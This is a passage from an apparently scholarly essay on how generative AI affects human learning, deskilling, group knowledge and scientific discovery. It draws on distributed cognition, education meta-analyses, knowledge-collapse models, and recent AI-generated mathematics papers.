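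Riva and colleagues also describe an experiment with 117 university students in which ChatGPT improved the essays that students wrote with it but made no significant difference to how much they learned about the subject or could apply elsewhere.

When people do learn from an AI, they may also learn its mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss an experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which 86 medical students practised a diagnostic task, some of them with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right in most cases but always wrong for one kind of difficult case. The students then worked alone. On the difficult cases, those who had received the advice were wrong 26 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for those who had not. In ambiguous cases that neither group had seen before, the students who had received the advice gave the answer the AI would have given 76 per cent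 of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the other group.

On the remaining cases, the students who had received advice made almost no errors, while the others made errors about 2 per cent of the time. The AI had therefore left the advised students with a single residue, roughly a shifted cutoff for their judgements, which helped slightly in some cases and did a lot of harm in others. A single average score would have hidden this. Salomon and his colleagues looked mainly for useful residues, but their definition does not require a residue to be useful.

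### People who already had the skill

Experienced workers might lose less skill from using AI, because they have already practised, or more, because they have more skill that can fade. Riva and colleagues cite a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers. While the lawyers had AI, it improved the drafting of juniors more than that of seniors. On a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no average gain.

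The juniors' results clearly show a large effect with a technology and little or no effect of it. The senior lawyers may have been able to see what was good about a draft and reuse the idea, while the juniors could only accept it. This guess does not hold everywhere, since the customer-support agents kept part of their gains when their AI assistant went down, and the newest agents had gained the most.

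The most worrying evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The AI was a detection system, not a generative one. Before doctors at several centres began using it routinely, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies without AI was 22.4 per cent, about a fifth lower.

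The doctors had no AI in either set of examinations, so its absence cannot explain this drop. But the study lacks a comparison with doctors who carried on without AI over the same period. The patients may have changed, or the doctors may have had more work. Once AI was available, the examinations that doctors still did without it may also have differed from those they did with it. The decline is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring unaided performance, but the study does not establish that AI caused it. The study also does not show whether generative AI would have a similar effect, since writing with a chatbot is very different from watching a screen for growths.

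### Does engagement decide what remains?

Salomon and his colleagues predicted that the residue, meaning what people can still do without the tool, would depend on how mindfully they had worked with it. People who think about the problem and use AI for explanations should learn, and people who copy its answers should not. This would explain a lot of the disagreement between the studies. Many of the findings fit the prediction, but few of the experiments tested it.

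Fan distinguishes the conditions that researchers assign from the share of the thinking that a person does. Someone given a tutor that provides only hints may click through them without reading, while someone given an unrestricted chatbot may try the problem first and then check every step of the reply. Fan counts three experiments that randomised how the AI helped, and none that randomised how the learner divided the work with it.

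| Study | What the researchers assigned | What the participants chose |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | No AI, a chatbot or a tutor that gave hints | What to ask and how much to think first |
| Fractions (Liu and colleagues) | AI or no AI | Whether to ask for answers, ask for hints or ignore the AI |
| Developers | AI or no AI | Whether to delegate the code or ask about it |
| Undergraduates (Contractor and Reyes) | AI allowed or forbidden | Whether to use it for explanations or for drafting |

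The differences in the last column are often large. In the second fraction experiment, the 61 per cent of the AI group who reported using it mainly to get answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who used it for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group's 77. Among the developers, those who asked about concepts or asked for explanations did better on the quiz than those who delegated the work. Contractor and Reyes found that students who used ChatGPT to explain things kept their gains in the test a week later, while students who had it write for them produced better essays at first but lost that advantage when they had to write alone.

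But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been keener or more able to begin with. In the fraction experiment, a further 12 per cent of the AI group said they had not used the AI at all. They solved 89 per cent of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group, although they had done the same work with no more help. They were probably better or more motivated from the start, even though the groups had not differed significantly on the three easy questions beforehand. The same kind of selection could also explain the 11-point gap between the people who asked for hints and the people who asked for answers.

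*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds signs of the same selection on a much larger scale. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice that suggests reliance on AI went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two major programming contests. The suggested explanation is that people have to qualify for such contests without AI, which selects those who use it to practise better rather than to replace their practice. Two programmers can therefore submit the same AI-assisted work but have learned very different amounts.

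The experiments that randomised the form of help only partly support Salomon. The school mathematics experiment is one of Fan's three, and its exam results are too uncertain to show that hints work better than answers. In another, by Kumar and colleagues, 968 adults practised responding to people with empathy while an AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, which shows that AI can help a lot when the learner does the work.

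The remaining experiment complicates a simple version of the theory, in which more effort is always better. Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. Students who got direct suggestions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who got only reflective questions, and a mixture of the two worked best. The Reading Partner had relied on reflective questions and left a residue, but many students in this experiment did not know what to do with such questions, and more effort does not help a beginner who cannot turn it into progress. The experiment is weaker evidence about what students could do later without feedback, since students can revise work without learning from it.

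Even a difference between randomised groups can be hard to interpret. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a study by Cabitza and Vicente in which medical students got AI advice, and some also learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. When the students later worked alone, those who had received this feedback correctly answered 56 per cent of the cases that followed a hidden rule, compared with 46 to 48 per cent for the others. This could mean that feedback helped them discover the rule, or only that it made them readier to answer "positive", which was the correct answer in all those cases. The students who had received feedback did worse on the ordinary cases, and the groups scored about the same overall.

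### Paying for help with logic puzzles

Charging for AI help is one way to influence how much people rely on it without telling them what to do. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people put six objects in order by following five logical rules. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes. For the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could ask for help, and then everyone worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object. Participants earned one point for a correct solution and lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other.

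People asked for help about twice as often when it was easy to get, 6.7 times on average compared with 3.3 when it was harder to get. All three groups got faster with practice, but the group with easy access to help improved least. It gained 1.3 correct objects per minute between the first and last periods, compared with 1.7 for the group with harder access and 2.0 for the group with no help. We would expect this order if help replaced practice. But the evidence is weak, because the difference between the easy-access and no-help groups passed only a lenient statistical test, and the three groups were equally accurate at the end.

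Wu and colleagues measured each person's "solo share", the fraction of time they spent on a puzzle before asking for help. Their stronger result is that people with a higher solo share improved more, even after controlling for initial ability. Each extra minute of independent work, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5 per cent better accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers at the end. The number of requests for help did not predict improvement after controlling for initial ability and measurement noise.

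This fits Salomon's view that how people use a technology matters more than how often. But nobody assigned the solo shares. Although the prices affected them, 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did, and they may have been the ones who enjoyed the puzzles. Solo share also measures time, so it cannot separate thoughtful engagement from practice. The assistant was a simple program that revealed correct answers but could not explain a rule, whereas a language model might have helped people learn by doing so.

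A better test would give everyone the same chatbot and vary only how they use it. Half the participants, chosen at random, might have to write down their own attempt before asking the chatbot anything, and everyone would take an unaided test some weeks later. Fan proposes experiments like this, with records of the conversations to check whether people actually worked differently. Hicks did something similar with the Writing Partner in 1993, when she told some students that they would have to teach others.

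### Is it the tool or the teaching?

A more basic problem with much of the research on AI in schools is that it doesn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the teaching method. If students who get feedback from ChatGPT learn more than students who get no feedback, the reason may be the feedback, and a teacher or a printed answer sheet might have worked as well. The psychologist Richard Clark made this criticism of research on educational media in 1983, arguing that researchers repeatedly credited new technologies for gains that came from the teaching methods used with them.

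Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) applied the criticism to a meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues in *ChatGPT in education. An effect in search of a cause*. The meta-analysis combined 62 studies and found a large average benefit of 0.70 standard deviations. Weidlich and colleagues argued that interpreting such a figure requires studies that describe exactly what the students with AI did, describe what the control group did, and measure learning validly. Only a small minority of the studies they checked met all three conditions.

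Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, checked all 62 to see whether the students with and without ChatGPT had the same teaching methods, the same practice at the kind of task in the final test, and the same amount of time. Of 63 comparisons, only 6 clearly matched on all three, 20 clearly did not match on at least one, and 37 did not give enough information to tell. When the teaching methods differed, they nearly always favoured the students with ChatGPT.

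In seven of the comparisons, the students with ChatGPT could also use it in the final test. In one of these, a translation test, ChatGPT translated for one group while the other worked by hand. Such a test measures an effect with the technology and can't show what the students had learned. That left 41 comparisons with a proper test of learning. The ChatGPT group did better in 27 of them, but the two groups had clearly received comparable teaching in only one of those 27. A second meta-analysis, which had reported an even larger benefit of 0.87, was retracted in April 2026 because its editors had lost confidence in the analysis.

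Lawson and colleagues do not conclude that ChatGPT is useless for learning, since missing information is not evidence of a flaw. But better-designed studies seem to find smaller effects. Across 13 randomised experiments, Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, about a quarter of the figure from Deng and colleagues. Results ranged from a loss of 0.19 in the school mathematics experiment to a gain of 0.34 for a tutor based on the course textbook. Learners tended to do worse when the system could do the practice for them and better when it coached them.

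The criticism of the weaker studies also applies to the physics trial, but less strongly. The AI tutor and the class followed similar principles, but each student had the tutor to themselves and could work at their own pace. Part of the benefit may have come from individual attention, which a human tutor could also provide at far greater cost.

Whether that matters depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know if a language model teaches better than a person asking the same questions has to match the teaching methods. A college deciding whether to allow ChatGPT cannot control what students do with it, so the comparison that Contractor and Reyes made is the right one for that decision, since it includes the students who used AI badly and those who did not use it at all.

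## What happens to a group's knowledge when its members use the same models?

Groups often depend on differences between their members, which tests of individuals don't measure. A college could test every student without AI, find that they had all learned more than last year's students, and still have a problem if they had all learned the same things and made the same mistakes. Hutchins argues that a group's cognitive properties depend on how it is organised, so nobody can predict them just by studying its members. In *Cognition in the Wild* he used a computer simulation to explore one part of that organisation, how members communicate.

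### Networks that interpret evidence together

Each member of Hutchins's simulated group is a small neural network, far simpler than a language model, that searches for a coherent interpretation of some evidence. Its units stand for possible beliefs. Units for compatible beliefs have positive links, so activity in one raises activity in the other, and units for incompatible beliefs have negative links. Evidence activates some units, activity spreads along the links, and the network settles into a pattern in which the active beliefs mostly support one another.

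*Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition Using a Computational Model*, by Smart, Sycara and Richardson, gives a medical example of this kind of network. Swollen lymph nodes raise the activity of "bacterial infection" and a runny nose lowers it. The bacterial and viral diagnoses suppress each other, so only one of them tends to stay active.

Even a single network can show confirmation bias. Once a pattern starts to form, its beliefs reinforce one another and inhibit competing ones, so it takes stronger evidence to change the result later. The interpretation a network reaches depends on the links that represent its background knowledge, the evidence it receives, and its initial pattern of activity. Networks that differ in any of these are likely to reach different interpretations if they communicate little or not at all.

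Hutchins varied how strongly activity in one network affected activity in the others, which he called persuasiveness, and when this communication began. Smart and colleagues report that when the networks communicated from the outset, the group usually showed more extreme confirmation bias than isolated networks did. The networks' influence on one another pushed them toward agreement, so the evidence often had too little effect.

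In a simplified example, a network leans towards reading A with a strength of 0.3 and then receives evidence for reading B with a strength of 0.5. Alone, it switches to B. But if five other networks also lean towards A and each adds 0.1, the total for A is 0.8, and the network stays with A. If all six receive the same evidence, none of them switches, although each would have done so alone.

In the extracts from his book in *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), Hutchins describes restarting the simulation with persuasiveness set higher each time. The networks moved faster and in groups, some to one interpretation and some to another, and then responded only a little to further evidence. Strong communication can therefore leave a group with two factions that are both hard to correct, instead of a single view.

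Shalizi thinks these models add nothing to the book's argument, as he says in his mostly hostile review, *Naval Collective Intelligence*. They don't show how often real teams behave this way. According to UCSD's *Computational demonstrations of cognitive processes that transcend the boundaries of individual agents*, Hutchins and a colleague meant their related simulations to refine researchers' concepts, not to reproduce any particular cultural process.

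Hutchins cites a 1982 study by Buckhout in which groups of witnesses to a crime described the suspect together. Their descriptions were more complete than those of individual witnesses, but also contained significantly more incorrect details. Pooling what people know can therefore add both knowledge and errors. The study did not test whether the witnesses would have done better by writing down their own memories first.

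### When everyone asks the same model

If six analysts each ask the same language model why a company's sales fell, and every reply gives a price rise as the cause, they will all arrive at their meeting leaning towards that explanation, much like networks that have communicated from the outset. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because their six opinions are partly one opinion repeated. For the same reason, a second model is a poor check on a first when their errors are correlated. The analysts' evidence may also become more alike if they all rely on the model's summaries and every summary leaves out the same competitor.

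But Hutchins's networks influenced one another continuously, so a slight leaning could grow. One analyst's opinion usually doesn't affect the model's reply to the next analyst. People's opinions can influence later models trained on their writing, but that takes much longer.

The analysts can also reduce the effect in ways the simulated networks could not, by asking different questions or having the model argue against the price explanation. Even identical requests can produce different replies, and a reply may contain evidence that none of the six knew about. The simulation therefore gives good reason to look for a loss of variety, but experiments are needed to show whether it happens.

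### Better stories, less variety

Riva and colleagues describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which 293 people wrote short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4, and 600 others evaluated the stories. The AI's ideas made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another, which might be a drawback for an editor putting together a varied collection.

The same trade-off matters when a group is searching for a solution. If each of n different ideas has an independent chance p of working, then

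chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If ten people have ten different ideas, and each idea has a 10 per cent chance of working, the group has a 65 per cent chance of finding a solution. Suppose AI raises the chance for each idea to 15 per cent, but the ten people now have only five different ideas. The group's chance falls to 56 per cent. With seven different ideas it would be 68 per cent, so a small loss of variety can be worth accepting for better ideas.

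Incentives can restore some of the variety. In a preregistered experiment by Jo and Raghavan, which Riva and colleagues also describe, rewarding writers for originality led them to copy fewer of the AI's suggestions word for word. Their texts were more diverse as a group, but still less diverse than texts written without AI. How similar the texts are therefore depends partly on what the writers are trying to achieve. A writer who only wants an acceptable text has little reason to reject a good suggestion just because other writers may have received it too.

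Scientists may face a similar conflict between their own interests and those of their field. Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who adopted AI tools published more and received more citations. But research that used AI covered a narrower range of topics, concentrating on those with plenty of data. The study is observational and covers decades of different AI tools, so it doesn't show what effect chatbots have had. The pattern makes sense, though, because scientists whose tools need data have a good reason to choose topics that have it, even if many others are choosing them too.

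AI can also influence how people talk to one another. In two randomised experiments, exposure to AI changed the language people shared, what they paid attention to as a group, how they understood the task and how closely they bonded. These effects appeared across different settings, tasks and levels of AI quality. Asking a member to stop using AI may therefore not give a team an independent opinion, because AI may already have influenced that person.

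### A model of eroding shared knowledge

Another worry, separate from people thinking alike, is that a community may stop producing knowledge that everyone can use. *Cognition, Distributed* notes that economists have long studied cases where individually rational choices harm the group. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use a mathematical model to show how accurate AI advice could create such a case.

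They assume that a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a whole community can share, and knowledge of the particular situation, and that each makes the other more useful. A physician, for example, has to know both how diseases work and what is wrong with the patient.

They also assume that effort spent learning produces both kinds of knowledge. A physician who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. Other people get most of the benefit of that addition, so the physician doesn't consider it when deciding how much effort to make.

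AI advice about the particular case then gives the physician less reason to make the effort. The patient may well get better treatment, but the profession learns less from the case. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the process to a simple equation:

next period's general knowledge = (1 − δ) × G + λ × e

Here G is the current stock of general knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ is the share of it that the community loses each period. People's average effort is e, and λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort adds. If G is 0.8, δ is 0.1 and λ is 0.2, the community loses 0.08 each period, and an effort of 0.4 exactly replaces it. If AI advice reduces effort to 0.32, people add only 0.064, and G falls to 0.784.

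The decline continues because effort is less rewarding when there is less general knowledge to combine it with. If effort stays at 40 per cent of the stock of general knowledge (G), the community loses 2 per cent of that stock every period and about half of it after 34 periods. At 50 per cent, the stock would stay the same, so a modest difference in how people respond to AI can determine whether shared knowledge lasts.

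In the full model, if people cut their effort sharply enough as the advice improves, a community can end up in a stable state with either plenty of general knowledge or none. More accurate advice increases the range of starting points from which a community loses all its general knowledge, and above a certain accuracy every community does. People's welfare may therefore rise with the accuracy of AI up to a point and then fall.

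Acemoglu and colleagues show that such a collapse is possible under their assumptions, but they do not report that it is happening. The closest evidence they cite comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, the number of questions fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. They also cite a study that found people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

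A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot leaves nothing for the next programmer to read, so the public record suffers. But that programmer may have learned just as much as before. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may now be happening in private chats and company wikis, which a count of public questions would miss. People may also spend the effort they save on harder problems, they add, and contribute to general knowledge that way. The result depends most on how sharply people reduce their effort as AI improves, which nobody has yet measured.

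The basic model also assumes that only people produce new general knowledge, although AI already helps to produce it, for instance by designing new proteins, as Acemoglu and colleagues note. In an extension of the model, AI systems generate useful data without human effort. Shared knowledge can still shrink if such data cannot fully replace what people contribute, but it no longer falls to zero.

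Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects to another simplification. The model's generations are identical and don't overlap, and each makes one decision about effort. Robbins argues that including older people, as evolutionary anthropologists do, would change the results about stability. Experienced physicians who go on teaching would certainly slow the loss of knowledge, but they might not prevent it if their successors, who had always relied on AI, had less to teach.

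The model implies a drastic policy, which a summary from the MIT Stone Center describes as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, to let shared knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. In medicine, a cap would give some patients worse advice now to prevent a loss that nobody has measured. Better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare in the model and makes collapse less likely, so the model also supports a gentler policy. For example, a hospital could ask physicians to publish what they learned from cases where the AI was wrong.

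The effect on a group's knowledge depends on how its members share AI, though. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presents a separate model in which AI gathers people's beliefs and feeds them back to the community. In this model, systems that each use local or specialised data reliably improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of conditions.

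### When it helps to converge

People sometimes become more alike because they have all found a better method. The customer-support assistant gave new agents access to the methods of the firm's best performers, and a firm has little reason to preserve the different ways its worst agents handle refunds.

Convergence can also make people more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann, whose experiment Riva and colleagues describe, gave 1,500 people 30 economic decisions. Talking to a language model brought people with opposite initial leanings closer together and made them more accurate on questions with an objective answer, even though the model measurably tended to agree with its users. When the researchers made the model more agreeable, people converged less, which suggests that an agreeable model can preserve differences that would be better lost.

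AI can also widen a group's search. A team that only knows its own field's methods can ask a model how engineers or biologists have handled a similar problem. Riva and colleagues cite a long-term case study of a healthcare system in which generative AI expanded how the organisation searched for, created and transferred knowledge. This happened only where the organisation also had suitable structures, processes and skills. A study of one organisation can't show how common such benefits are, but it does show that shared models don't always narrow what a group knows.

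Riva and colleagues predict that teams relying on the same models and prompts will produce less varied solutions unless people spend some time generating ideas independently. Hutchins's simulation suggests the same precaution, since his networks could reach different interpretations as long as they did not communicate too much. To test this, researchers could give every team the same model and randomly vary whether members consult it before or after writing down their own ideas. They would need to compare each team's best idea as well as the average, because a team looking for one solution can ignore the rest.

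## Is generative AI a participant in producing knowledge?

A team can measure how a shared model affects its ideas without deciding whether the model is a member. Scientists who publish a result they found with AI face that decision more directly, because readers want to know who found it and who will deal with any mistakes.

"Participant" can mean at least four things, and the ship Hutchins studied has an example of each. The gyrocompass makes a difference to the result, and when it failed the team had to find a new way of working. A bearing-taker replies and adapts, such as by taking a bearing again when the plotter doubts it. The plotter understands the result and knows why the pencil lines show where the ship is. The captain answers for the result, and has to explain why if the ship runs aground, even if someone else misread a scale.

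A participant can have one of these roles without the others. A bearing-taker may supply a correct number without understanding it, and a captain may answer for a position without having seen anyone plot it. Showing that AI made a large difference to a discovery therefore doesn't show that the AI understood it or could answer for it.

### Who knows what an experiment has found?

Sociologists and philosophers had a similar argument about physics long before language models. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina spent more than a decade observing two laboratories, one of them CERN, the European centre for particle physics. *Distributed Cognition in Epistemic Cultures* (Giere, 2002) describes what she found at CERN. An experiment might involve 1,000 people from universities around the world, who joined and left over several years. Nobody knew everything needed to make it work, so authority was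 spread out along with expertise, and the leaders coordinated more than they commanded.

Knorr Cetina concluded that no person or small group produced the resulting knowledge, and that the knower was the experiment itself. She wrote that the experiment had a kind of self-knowledge, because its participants were always testing its parts and telling one another what they had learned.

Giere agrees with her about how the physicists work. He imagines 100 people running a detector to collect data on the mass of the Higgs boson. No number of people could do this without the machines, so he credits the ability to the people and machines together. He says the same of a single sailor with a telescopic sight, who can measure a landmark's direction to within one degree but would struggle to get within five with the naked eye.

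But Giere holds, as he does about the navigation team, that only people know things. He thinks Knorr Cetina assumed that new knowledge must have a special knower, and chose the experiment because she had ruled out the individual physicists. Giere separates producing knowledge from having it. No physicist could produce the result alone, but any of them can read it and know it in the ordinary sense. He suggests saying "This experiment has shown that", so that only the people who draw the conclusion are said to know it.

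Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, replies that Giere can't hold both that the production of knowledge is distributed and that only people can turn data into knowledge. The Hubble Space Telescope's equipment captures data, sends it to Earth and puts it into a form that people can read, but someone still has to interpret and endorse the data before it becomes knowledge. If only a person can do this, Vaesen argues, then the person produces the knowledge and the telescope merely supplies data, which is the traditional picture that distributed cognition was supposed to replace. He adds that, on Giere's assumptions, even if the machine did all the calculations and wrote a brilliant report on the age of the universe, there would be no knowledge until a scientist approved the report.

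Vaesen's argument gives too much credit to the final step. An inspector at a car factory decides whether a car may leave, but studying only the inspector would not explain how the car was built. Similarly, a scientist can sensibly approve the report only if there are good reasons to trust the telescope and the calculations, and those reasons concern the whole process. Giere himself says, in a 2007 passage that Vaesen quotes, that scientific knowledge requires knowing that the results "are reliably produced".

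Vaesen is right that Giere's restriction needs a defence, since explaining how the telescope works doesn't show that only people can know things. Giere himself doesn't believe there is an objective fact about which way of talking is correct. He wants researchers to choose the one that gives the best overall view of modern science.

### 722 manuscripts and a spanning tree

Vaesen imagined a machine-written report, and mathematicians now have hundreds of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published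 results on roughly 9 per cent of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model mostly worked from a single prompt.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a related construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions. The 722 manuscripts are not all independent results, since one mistake can invalidate several that share an idea.

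Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is a small number, but it includes only the mistakes found within a day. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company itself had warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

A formal proof is one that a computer can check. Mathematicians often use Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved, so a step that depended on a wrong sign would fail. The Xena Project, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), found that about 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code.

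Lean does not check whether the formal theorem matches the one stated in the paper. For example, if someone declares 3 and 5 to be natural numbers, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. A person who overlooked this could get a valid proof of a slightly different theorem. So someone still has to read the definitions and the statement, although that is usually far less work than checking the proof.

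Chen reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed two days to check each of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, checking them all would take about 800 working days.

A paper from the following month, by the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, shows a different arrangement. It concerns minimum spanning trees. If a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows what each possible link would cost, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. The paper gives a way to find such a tree without making random choices, in time that grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had looked for such a method for decades.

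Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, discussed the paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The three authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

| | OpenAI's manuscripts | The spanning-tree paper |
|---|---|---|
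| Who proposed the main ideas? | An unreleased OpenAI model | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Who or what checked them? | Lean for some, and readers after publication | The three authors |
| Who understood them on publication? | Probably nobody understood them all | The three authors |
| Who vouches for them? | OpenAI | The three authors |

AI proposed the main ideas in both cases, so the two differ mostly in what people did afterwards. Khanna and his co-authors could explain their algorithm to a sceptical colleague on the day it appeared. For many of OpenAI's manuscripts, someone still had to learn the work well enough to explain it.

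Giere's distinction helps with a theorem whose proof Lean has accepted but nobody has studied. A mathematician who has read the formal statement and has good reason to trust Lean can know that the theorem is true without knowing why. Much scientific knowledge is like this for everyone outside a small field, but until recently someone inside the field nearly always knew why.

### Scientists and language models in Lyon

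OpenAI's model made a large difference with little conversation, but researchers at the École normale supérieure de Lyon had seen almost the reverse in July 2025. Thirty-two people, including six organisers, met there for two days to try out language models on research problems. They came from fields as far apart as physics and translation studies, and worked in five teams with different data, such as accounts of dreams or figures on Covid-19. *Ce que l'IA fait à l'écriture scientifique* (Ferret, Abry and colleagues, 2025) studies the event using Hutchins's account of distributed cognition. One researcher observed in detail, and the participants helped to interpret the observations.

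The models changed how team members worked with one another. A chat normally has one user, so in several teams one member became the main contact with the model, while others started private chats. This made it harder for the teams to reason together. They responded by putting prompts and replies on a screen or a whiteboard, and often one person typed while the rest argued about the wording.

One team wanted to know which of three English translations of Émile Zola's novel *La Curée* was the most literal. The two translation specialists knew what they meant by "literal", but the word alone wasn't enough to get a useful answer from the model, so they broke it down into signs the model could detect, such as whether a translation had more or fewer words than the original. This also let the biologist or programmer on the team follow the argument. The benefit came from having to instruct the model,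 before it had produced any output, and an inquisitive student might have had the same effect.

The participants mostly regarded the model as a tool but sometimes spoke of it as something closer to a colleague. After one participant explained an idea to another, the second suggested that he explain it to the model in the same way. They also checked the model's work constantly. The Covid-19 team was delighted with a graph the model produced, then noticed that the statistical method behind it, though usable, was not the best one.

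Ferret and colleagues conclude that handing writing and analysis to the model took as much human work as before. They didn't measure the work, and the participants were unusually critical users at a two-day event where little was at stake. The models on the local computers were weaker than the commercial models of the time, and every team ended up using commercial models as well.

That conclusion quickly became outdated, at least in mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that a language model can now produce a decent, and sometimes excellent, result within an hour with little or no help from a mathematician. The observation about private chats may hold for longer, because it depends on how people share a conversation rather than on the model's capability.

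### Four views of what the AI was doing

People who agree about all these events still describe the AI's part in them differently. They accept that the AI made a difference and disagree mostly about understanding and responsibility.

| View of AI | Makes a difference? | Replies and adapts? | Understands? | Who answers for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cultural technology | Yes, as print did | Yes, but so does a market | No | People and institutions |
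| A participant whose agency derives from people | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | People and institutions |
| A constituent of the system, but not an agent | Yes | Yes, through language | Not necessarily | People |
| A discoverer | Yes, it had the main idea | Not necessarily | In at least some sense | Someone else |

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans defend the first view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They argue that large models give people a new way to use what others have learned, as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies did before, and that it is a mistake to think of the models mainly as intelligent agents. A technology can transform science without understanding the information it carries, as print did.

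The comparison with markets is harder to dismiss than the comparison with print. Print gives readers only what someone has already written, and they have to combine the ideas themselves, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra did the combining and proposed an algorithm that nobody had written down. But a market price can also be a new and useful number that no buyer or seller knew beforehand, and few people would say that the market discovered it by thinking. A technology can therefore produce something new from what many people know without being an agent.

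Still, the model's ideas differ from a price because they came with reasons, so Khanna and his co-authors could take them apart, check each step and simplify them. The cultural technology view explains well where the model's materials came from, but it explains less about how the model found the right combination on this problem. People need to know that to predict which problems the model will solve next.

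Granata (2025), in *Notes on a sociology of generative knowledge*, gives AI a larger part, calling it a hybrid participant whose agency is "derivative yet consequential". Its agency is derivative because it depends on people's purposes and data and on the rules of institutions, and consequential because it affects what researchers think of, search for and act on. This fits the October manuscripts rather well, since OpenAI supplied the problems and the model chose how to approach them.

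However, an employee also pursues someone else's purposes and follows their rules, and we still hold employees responsible for what they do. So the fact that an AI's purposes come from other people can't fully explain why it isn't responsible for its work. We would also have to add that an employee can make a promise, lose a job or put things right, while a model can do these things only in a limited sense or through the company that runs it.

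Granata also wants researchers to be able to trace a claim back to the data, prompts and reviews behind it. He says his argument does not extend to settings where outsiders can't do this, and gives closed platforms such as OpenAI's as an example. His argument therefore applies less well to the manuscripts than it first appears to, because an unreleased model wrote them.

A more cautious view treats AI as part of the system that produces knowledge without calling it an agent. Giere's account allows this. Noller develops a version of the view for language models. He says they take part in human thinking by responding in language, though they lack the bodily involvement of a human partner. He wants to avoid treating a model as either a kind of person or a mere instrument, and concludes that society should govern models as part of extended human agency rather than as independent moral subjects.

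We don't need to know what goes on inside the model to apply this view. We couldn't explain where the main ideas of the spanning-tree paper came from without mentioning GPT-6.2 Astra. The paper also depended on a data centre's cooling system, but a study that follows information through the work can leave that out because it carried no information about spanning trees. That dependence is a more serious objection to Noller's stronger claim that AI can become part of a person's own agency, which raises the dispute about the extended mind.

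The psychologist and designer Donald Norman, who co-led a laboratory where researchers worked on distributed cognition, also sees AI as one node in a network. In *Beyond Human Categories*, he argues that it is a mistake to ask whether AI is conscious, creative or intelligent, because these are questions about people and animals, and we can't answer them properly even for ourselves. He may be right about consciousness, but researchers can test much of what people mean by "understanding". For example, they could change one assumption of a theorem and ask the model which step of the proof now fails, or ask it to adapt the proof to a related problem. Anyone who relies on a model's explanations has a practical reason to want the results of such tests.

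Finally, one can call the AI a discoverer. If Khanna and his co-authors had received their main ideas in a letter from a stranger, they would surely have said that the stranger discovered the algorithm. The model learned its mathematics from other people's work, but the stranger would have too. The model may not have chosen the problem, but doctoral students often get their problems from a supervisor and still get credit for the solution.

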